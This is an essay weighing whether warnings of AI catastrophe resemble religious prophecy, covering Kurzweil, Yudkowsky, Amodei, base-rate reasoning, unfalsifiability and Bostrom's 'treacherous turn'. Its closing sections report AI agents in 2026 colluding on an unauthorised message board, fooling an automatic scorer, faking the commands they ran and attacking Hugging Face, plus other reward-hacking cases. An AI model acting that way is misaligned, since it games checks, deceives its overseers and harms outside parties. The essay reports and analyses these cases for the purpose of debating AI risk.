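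Kurzweil also has a lot in common with the American evangelical writer Hal Lindsey. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), Lindsey calculated that the last days could come within about forty years of Israel's foundation in 1948. The Rapture would come first, then seven years of tribulation and a thousand years of peace. Finally, Christ would take apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them as a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The Singularity comes at the end of the fifth, and intelligence then spreads through all matter. He also discusses the possibility that advanced civilisations create a new universe and leave this one, which sounds rather like the Rapture.

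Both men expect the world to change completely within a generation, in stages they can describe beforehand. But Lindsey thinks God alone will cause the change, that technology mostly makes things worse, and that people can do little except choose to believe. Kurzweil thinks people will start the process by inventing better computers. Lindsey got his timetable from scripture and Kurzweil got his from trends in computing, so one could believe either without taking the other seriously. Lindsey's forty-year period ended in the late 1980s, and Kurzweil's ends in 2045.

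Very little of this is about AI risk, because Kurzweil and Moravec mainly made promises. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who did much to develop the idea of the Singularity, is closer to Soares. In 1993 he predicted superhuman intelligence by 2030 at the latest, and warned that such a machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. His warning involves no resurrection or new bodies, so most of the parallels Geraci found do not apply to it.

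*Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, by Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, includes something frightening. Some of its examples are openly religious. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church to worship a god based on AI, closed it in 2021 and announced its return in 2023. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity were "the same thing" in his mind.

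The frightening example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded. It imagines a future AI that aims to do as much good as possible, and therefore to exist as soon as possible. To encourage people to build it, the AI will torture forever anyone who heard about it and did not help. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the idea, saying it had psychologically damaged some readers. Epstein calls it "AI hell", and the likeness is very close. But the Basilisk punishes people for failing to serve it, whereas the AI that Soares fears would not care what anyone had believed or done. Someone who took the Basilisk seriously would also hurry to build the AI, which anyone who took Soares seriously would refuse to do.

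Epstein thinks that technologists repeat religious patterns because they are afraid of death, and that people would do better to look after one another and accept that they will die. But he doesn't conclude from this that AI is safe.

Gareth Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, makes a similar diagnosis of Yudkowsky in particular. Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda died in 2004 at nineteen, and Yudkowsky wrote a eulogy that refused any comfort. Watkins finds it moving. He admits that he cannot tell whether AI will kill us all, but says that Yudkowsky was never really writing about AI, only about death. He also says that it harms everyone to treat Yudkowsky as a serious person. This dismissal does not fit well with Watkins's uncertainty, because someone who doesn't know whether AI will kill us has good reason to listen to an argument that it will, even if grief led Yudkowsky to make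 it.

### A fault in some of the people who warn

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to avoid "doomerism". He means the belief that doom is inevitable, which he calls false and self-fulfilling, and more generally thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". In 2023 and 2024, he says, some of the least sensible people got the most attention, often on social media. They used off-putting language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. A backlash followed, and politicians began to think more about AI's opportunities than its risks. Amodei regrets this because he thinks the world is considerably closer to real danger than it was in 2023.

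Amodei holds optimists to the same standard. His earlier essay on the benefits of AI said that nobody should treat them as a prophecy of salvation, and he now adds in a footnote that prophecies of salvation and doom are unhelpful for basically the same reasons. O'Connell also paired the two in his "binary eschatology", but Amodei goes on to describe the danger in ordinary terms. He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appears in about 2027. He thinks a competent security official might call this the most serious threat to national security in a century.

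Amodei disagrees with the pessimists mainly about how likely the worst outcome is. As he describes their argument, companies train AI on many kinds of tasks, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them. The AI therefore learns to seek power in general, and eventually takes it from us. Amodei thinks people mistake this vague argument for a proof. In his experience, it is very hard to predict what an AI will learn from its training, and today's models seem to have picked up a range of humanlike personalities from human writing.

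Amodei is not fully reassured by this, because a model might learn to rebel from reading science fiction, or decide that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. He thinks that if even a few such oddities are both persistent and destructive, a very capable AI could threaten everyone. He doesn't base this reasoning on the religious comparison, which he uses only to criticise how other people think and talk.

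### A label in place of an answer

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls Amodei's term "quasi-religious" an ad hominem attack that lowers the standing of anyone much more worried than Amodei. He thinks it also helps Amodei distance himself from people who say similar things about him. He argues that when companies are trying to build superhuman machines, plain talk about them is bound to sound like science fiction. He blames the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with money and power at stake, who in his view sound far more religious than the people they attack.

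His example is Andreessen, who called AI the "Philosopher's Stone", the substance alchemists hoped would turn base metals into gold. Andreessen's 2023 essay has better examples. In it he promises every child a tutor that offers "the machine version of infinite love", and he calls developing AI a moral obligation. If sounding religious discredits a view about AI, it also discredits Andreessen's.

Peter Thiel, an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute, uses the religious vocabulary literally, and against people who warn about AI. Thelot had cast the AI as the Antichrist, but in a recording that Gizmodo reported, Thiel said the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer" (the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky). *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reported that he has since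 described AI regulation as a step towards a "one world government".

Harlan Stewart of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that Amodei makes his critics look like "crazy weirdos" without saying which critics he means. Stewart also thinks Amodei misplaces the burden of proof by wanting critics to prove that companies' research will destroy the world, when the companies should have to show that it will not.

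Stewart is right about the missing names. Amodei gives no example of the religious language, so readers cannot tell whether he means anonymous social media accounts or Soares and Yudkowsky. He also quotes no one when he criticises the pessimists' argument, which he says assumes an AI that pursues a single narrow goal. Yudkowsky has replied that it does not, that a superintelligence that wanted a hundred things would be just as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, and that he talked about one goal because it is easier to explain. If Amodei had quoted someone, readers could have checked who was right.

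But Amodei has a point about tone. Mowshowitz himself says that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development was a mistake, and that some proposed laws would have applied to AI systems that were too small. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows for no exceptions, and readers who notice that Soares is less certain in interviews may trust the book less. Amodei also disputes the pessimists' reasoning at some length rather than relying on the label. Andreessen's talk of the Philosopher's Stone does not count against Amodei, who had already rejected prophecies of salvation in a footnote.

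Amodei's own essay is more embarrassing. Mowshowitz teases him for complaining about science fiction after opening with a scene from *Contact*, Carl Sagan's story about a message from aliens. Amodei also calls AI a rite of passage that will test humanity's character, finds hope in the thousands of researchers who have devoted their careers to steering it, and looks forward to a beautiful society if we pass the test. This story fits Thelot's six stages better than Soares's argument does.

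The charge of fatalism doesn't fit Soares and Yudkowsky very well either, since they think people can still decide not to build a superintelligence. Amodei thinks we could survive powerful AI but that nobody can stop it from coming. In his view, it was probably inevitable once the transistor existed. He heads a company that builds AI, so he has an interest in believing this, though it may still be true.

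## Whether a religious shape counts against a warning

Anyone who concludes that Amodei is wrong because he runs an AI company commits the genetic fallacy, judging a belief by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. Thelot comes close to this in telling policymakers not to worry much about warnings that express ancient anxieties. But the history of a belief can matter if it suggests that people would have believed it whatever the facts were.

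### Where a belief came from

In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who later gave the Big Bang its name, thought the theory owed its appeal to Genesis. He may have been right about the appeal, but in the 1960s astronomers detected radiation left over from a hot early universe. Hoyle's theory of a universe without a beginning could not easily explain it.

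A better argument than Hoyle's is that a belief is suspect if people would hold it whether or not it were true. A driver learns nothing from a fuel gauge that always reads full, but shouldn't conclude that the tank is empty. Likewise, if people would predict the end of the world whether or not it was coming, their predictions are worthless as evidence but could still be correct.

Fear of AI may not work like the broken gauge. If people attached their fear of the end of the world to whatever machine was new, they should have done so early in the Industrial Revolution. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for such fears from about the 1770s and finds none. Benjamin Franklin saw at once that balloons would change war, but he hoped they might persuade rulers that war was foolish. This is slight evidence against the comparison with the gauge, though people in the 1770s still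 feared the Last Judgement. If Peters is right that discarded religious beliefs come back in scientific form, the fear would have moved to technology only after faith had declined.

How much a warning's resemblance to religion should count against it depends on how much more common that resemblance is among false warnings than among true ones. Suppose someone gives a certain kind of warning a 10% chance of being true before considering whether it resembles religion. Out of 1,000 such warnings, 100 would be true and 900 false. If 40% of the true warnings and 80% of the false ones resemble religion, then 40 of the 760 that do are true, or about 5%. If 80% of both kinds resemble religion, then 80 of the 800 that do are true, and the probability stays at 10%.

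People who discount the warnings can argue that false warnings are much more likely than true ones to resemble religion. Stories about the end of the world have always found an audience, so someone who invents a false one, or talks himself into believing it, will probably borrow from the old ones. But any true warning of human extinction would also have to share a good deal with religion, including the claims that everyone might die, that time is short and that most people have not noticed.

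Some resemblances to religion are stronger evidence against a warning than others. A date within the believer's lifetime, as Kurzweil's 2045 is for many of his followers, seems much more likely in a false prophecy than in a true one, and so does a reward reserved for believers. Soares offers no such reward, so his warning probably deserves a smaller discount than the one in the example. Even the full discount would leave a 5% chance, and few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing.

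People can also easily count the resemblance twice. Someone who starts at a 10% probability because the warning sounds like prophecy can't then lower it to 5% for the same reason.

The resemblance to religion is most useful to people who can't judge the arguments for themselves. O'Connell admitted that he couldn't refute the arguments, so he had some excuse for relying on it, but a computer scientist has less. A mistake in Russell's argument about misstated goals would be a much better reason to reject it than its resemblance to the Midas myth, and the resemblance doesn't make up for failing to find a mistake.

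### The record of failed prophecies

Past prophecies might show how large the discount should be. In 2010 a LessWrong user called taw recommended the "outside view" in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable*. Taking the outside view means setting aside the details of a case and asking how similar cases, its reference class, turned out. taw put the Singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world", good or evil, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. taw put cryonics in the class of things that promise eternal or very long life, and gave that class 0% too.

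Roko, the user the Basilisk is named after, asked in the comments why the method works. He answered that things that look alike often share hidden causes, and these determine what happens. Cryonics looks like an afterlife in some ways and like a heart transplant in others. Another user, RolfAndreassen, proposed a class of technologies that bring people back from what once counted as irreversible death, including transplants and resuscitation. Cryonics looks much more promising in that class. But he then pointed out that his successful examples all involved the heart, which is basically a pump, whereas cryonics has to preserve a brain.

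Yudkowsky called this game "reference class tennis". He replied to taw by putting taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he also gave a success rate of zero. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he replied more fully that the evidence for the outside view comes from experiments on ordinary tasks. In one, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was when they said they usually finished.

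Yudkowsky thought failed prophecies were a poor guide to the arrival of an AI that can improve itself, because they differ from one another and from AI in too many ways. Earlier results are a good guide when the new case is very much like the old ones, as a student's next essay is like the last. He compared that kind of prediction to drawing another ball from the same barrel. When the cases differ as much as prophecies and AI do, he thought, people usually pick the comparison class that gives the answer they already want.

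taw had a fair response to some of this. Unusual things do happen, but people seldom predict them reliably, and a detailed argument comes with no guarantee against bias. Another commenter, Larks, listed cases in which the outside view had worked over decades. People thought in the 1890s that coal was about to run out and in the 1960s that food would, and each time the economy went on growing. Yudkowsky accepted these as good examples but suspected that Larks had chosen them because they came out the right way. He offered flight, nuclear weapons and the moon landing in return.

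The economist Robin Hanson had chosen a different reference class, the few times in history when growth suddenly sped up. In Yudkowsky's summary, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson expected that in the next period of growth the economy would double every week or two. Dividing 15 years by the earlier speed-ups gives roughly three weeks to three months, so his figure looks too fast on these numbers, but any of these rates would transform the world. The outside view thus led taw to forecast no new world and Hanson to forecast a very sudden one.

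Yudkowsky also accused Hanson of using the outside view to end the argument. Hanson replied in the comments that this was unfair, since he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. He said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded a forecast's ideas are. An outside view usually relies on surface features already known to be useful, while an inside view needs less familiar ideas and longer chains of inference. Hanson thought such chains deserved extra wariness, and that saying so was not an attempt to end the conversation. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson did not usually try to end it, but maintained that Hanson had done so in the post Yudkowsky quoted.

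Hanson's standard is more useful than either taw's zero success rate or Yudkowsky's objection about "reference class tennis". By that standard, taw's class is poorly grounded because it groups Hal Lindsey's reading of scripture with forecasts based on computing. Yudkowsky's case also has trouble meeting it. He said in 2010 that he preferred to reason about causes and make "weak, vague predictions", but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a strong prediction about the outcome. His 2010 defence fits a claim that AI might be very dangerous better than it fits the book's title.

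Even if taw's class were a good one, a record of no successes would not make the next success impossible. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession for such cases. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the probability that the next case succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If 200 people had predicted a new world and none had been right, the probability that the next one would be right is 1/202, or about 0.5%. With 20 past cases, it would be 1/22, or about 4.5%.

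The rule assumes that the cases are alike, which Yudkowsky denies. It would also give the same 0.5% to the warning of a man shouting on a street corner, so the figure can't be a reason to take the warning about AI more seriously than his. Any such reason has to come from the details that taw wanted to set aside. Still, a 0.5% chance of eight billion deaths is too large to ignore, since it amounts to an expected 40 million deaths.

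Counting failed predictions of extinction has another problem. Nobody would be left to record a correct one, so people who look back will always find a success rate of zero, whether extinction was very unlikely or they were lucky. The record is therefore weaker evidence against extinction than it looks. This defence doesn't work for most religious prophecies, because their fulfilment would have left witnesses. If the Rapture had come on Lindsey's schedule, many people would have remained on earth and noticed that others had disappeared.

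### Whether any evidence could count against it

Lindsey's prediction could be seen to fail once its forty years ran out. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the case for AI doom can't be tested even in this way. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They describe the method of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as closer to theology than to science. This charge is more serious than Andreessen's talk of cults, because it concerns more than the book's religious sound, which they think would be an unfair reason to dismiss it. They say that belief in a flat Earth is false but not theological, because it starts from something people observe. Yudkowsky and Soares, they say, reason at length about immensely powerful beings that do not exist, illustrate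 the reasoning with parables and predict nothing about present AI that could turn out wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's friendly behaviour is weak evidence of its motives, because companies trained it to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They also reject the evidence in the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which includes an AI that cheated on coding tasks and another, Grok, that called itself "MechaHitler". They argue that these are human failings and so don't support the prediction that AI will have alien motives.

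In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K., a LessWrong user, points to a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals, which is hard to call a human failing. S.K. also notes that nobody had tricked Grok. An employee had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and it went much further than that. S.K.'s last point, that humans with ordinary human motives have committed genocide, seems the most important. A very powerful machine with those motives would be dangerous enough, so it doesn't matter much whether a machine's motives are alien.

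As for the cookies, S.K. observes that no existing AI could survive without people or take over from them, so an AI would gain nothing by trying. The absence of plots is therefore less reassuring than it is in an office, where a poisoner could succeed today. But this argument also seems to leave no way to test the theory until it is too late.

The legal scholar John Danaher noticed this difficulty in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). In one version of the problem of evil, critics of theism point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer burning to death unseen in a forest, and infer that it probably serves none. Sceptical theists are believers who reply that human minds are too limited to know what reasons God might have. Bostrom argues similarly about AI. Suppose engineers test a powerful AI in a closed environment and it behaves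 well every time. Bostrom warns that it may be behaving well in order to get out, and will turn on people once they can't stop it. He calls this the "treacherous turn".

Both replies have troubling consequences. A sceptical theist who finds a child bleeding in the woods has to wonder whether the suffering serves some greater good, and so whether to help. Someone who accepts the treacherous turn has to wonder whether a self-driving car is already hiding its intelligence. Danaher sees two opposite conclusions one might draw. The treacherous turn may be an absurd idea, like refusing to believe that the sun will rise tomorrow because past sunrises don't guarantee another. Or Bostrom may be right, in which case people should be even more worried than Bostrom is and stop AI research altogether. Danaher sees some merit in both conclusions. He is not mocking anyone, and he writes that legitimate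 concerns about AI could easily survive his criticism.

His comparison fits an AI so clever that it never makes a mistake, but engineers will build weaker AIs first. Researchers can study those, though they could never study a series of weaker gods, and the weaker AIs ought to deceive people clumsily before any AI does it perfectly. Nobody can observe in advance whether a superintelligence would kill everyone or be safe. But the argument that it would kill everyone depends on several smaller claims that tests could already show to be false. These are that AI will pursue goals nobody gave it, get round obstacles instead of giving up, and hide what it is doing when that helps.

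In the discussion of Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter resisted the demand for testable predictions, maintaining that many of the arguments are necessarily logical because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable. That justifies taking the possibility seriously but does little to justify near certainty. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the same forum, takes roughly this position. It accepts the demand for testable predictions and expresses caution about assigning high probabilities to doom, partly because people argue for it in such different ways.

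The attacks by OpenAI agents on other companies in 2026 were a serious test of the smaller claims. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some found a way to make it look as though they had run a different command from the one they had run. Yet the investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to deceive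 the scorer.

This is close to what Soares had predicted training on hard problems would produce. But other people expected something similar. One commenter under Barnett and colleagues' essay cites a 1998 paper in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist by rewarding it for riding towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting the reward. Barnett and colleagues also list this sort of cheating among the most plausible future risks. The attack is therefore evidence against the view that AI would do only what people asked, but it does little to settle whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

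The test may also explain much of the behaviour. A reader of the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out that the exercises told the agents to hack and that many were impossible to solve in the intended way. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, blames OpenAI, which he says removed restrictions from a fairly common technology and let it act freely. He is probably right that OpenAI was reckless. But Soares never said that engineers would be careful, and he worries about hurried companies like this one.

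The attack is more directly relevant to Barnett and colleagues' positive case. They expect engineers to make AI safe as they made cars and planes safe, by finding faults and fixing them over many versions. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will stop working once an AI is strong enough to take over, because people will then get only one try. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They note that Microsoft is already too powerful to switch off easily but still can't take over the world, and they expect AI to spend a long time between those two points. OpenAI's agents were somewhere in that range, and people did catch them and study what had gone wrong. However, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. One of the investigators, writing for Planned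 Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

A second METR report, from October, shows that people who worry about AI can also report that the danger is low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models' misalignment, meaning their pursuit of goals people did not intend, posed little risk of catastrophe that summer. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. Still, a sceptical theist could hardly write an equivalent report about God, since no observation would lead him to conclude that God had been mostly absent in a given year.

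Low risk from one summer's models is weak evidence of how stronger ones will behave. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again judged the catastrophic risk low, but also judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating research.
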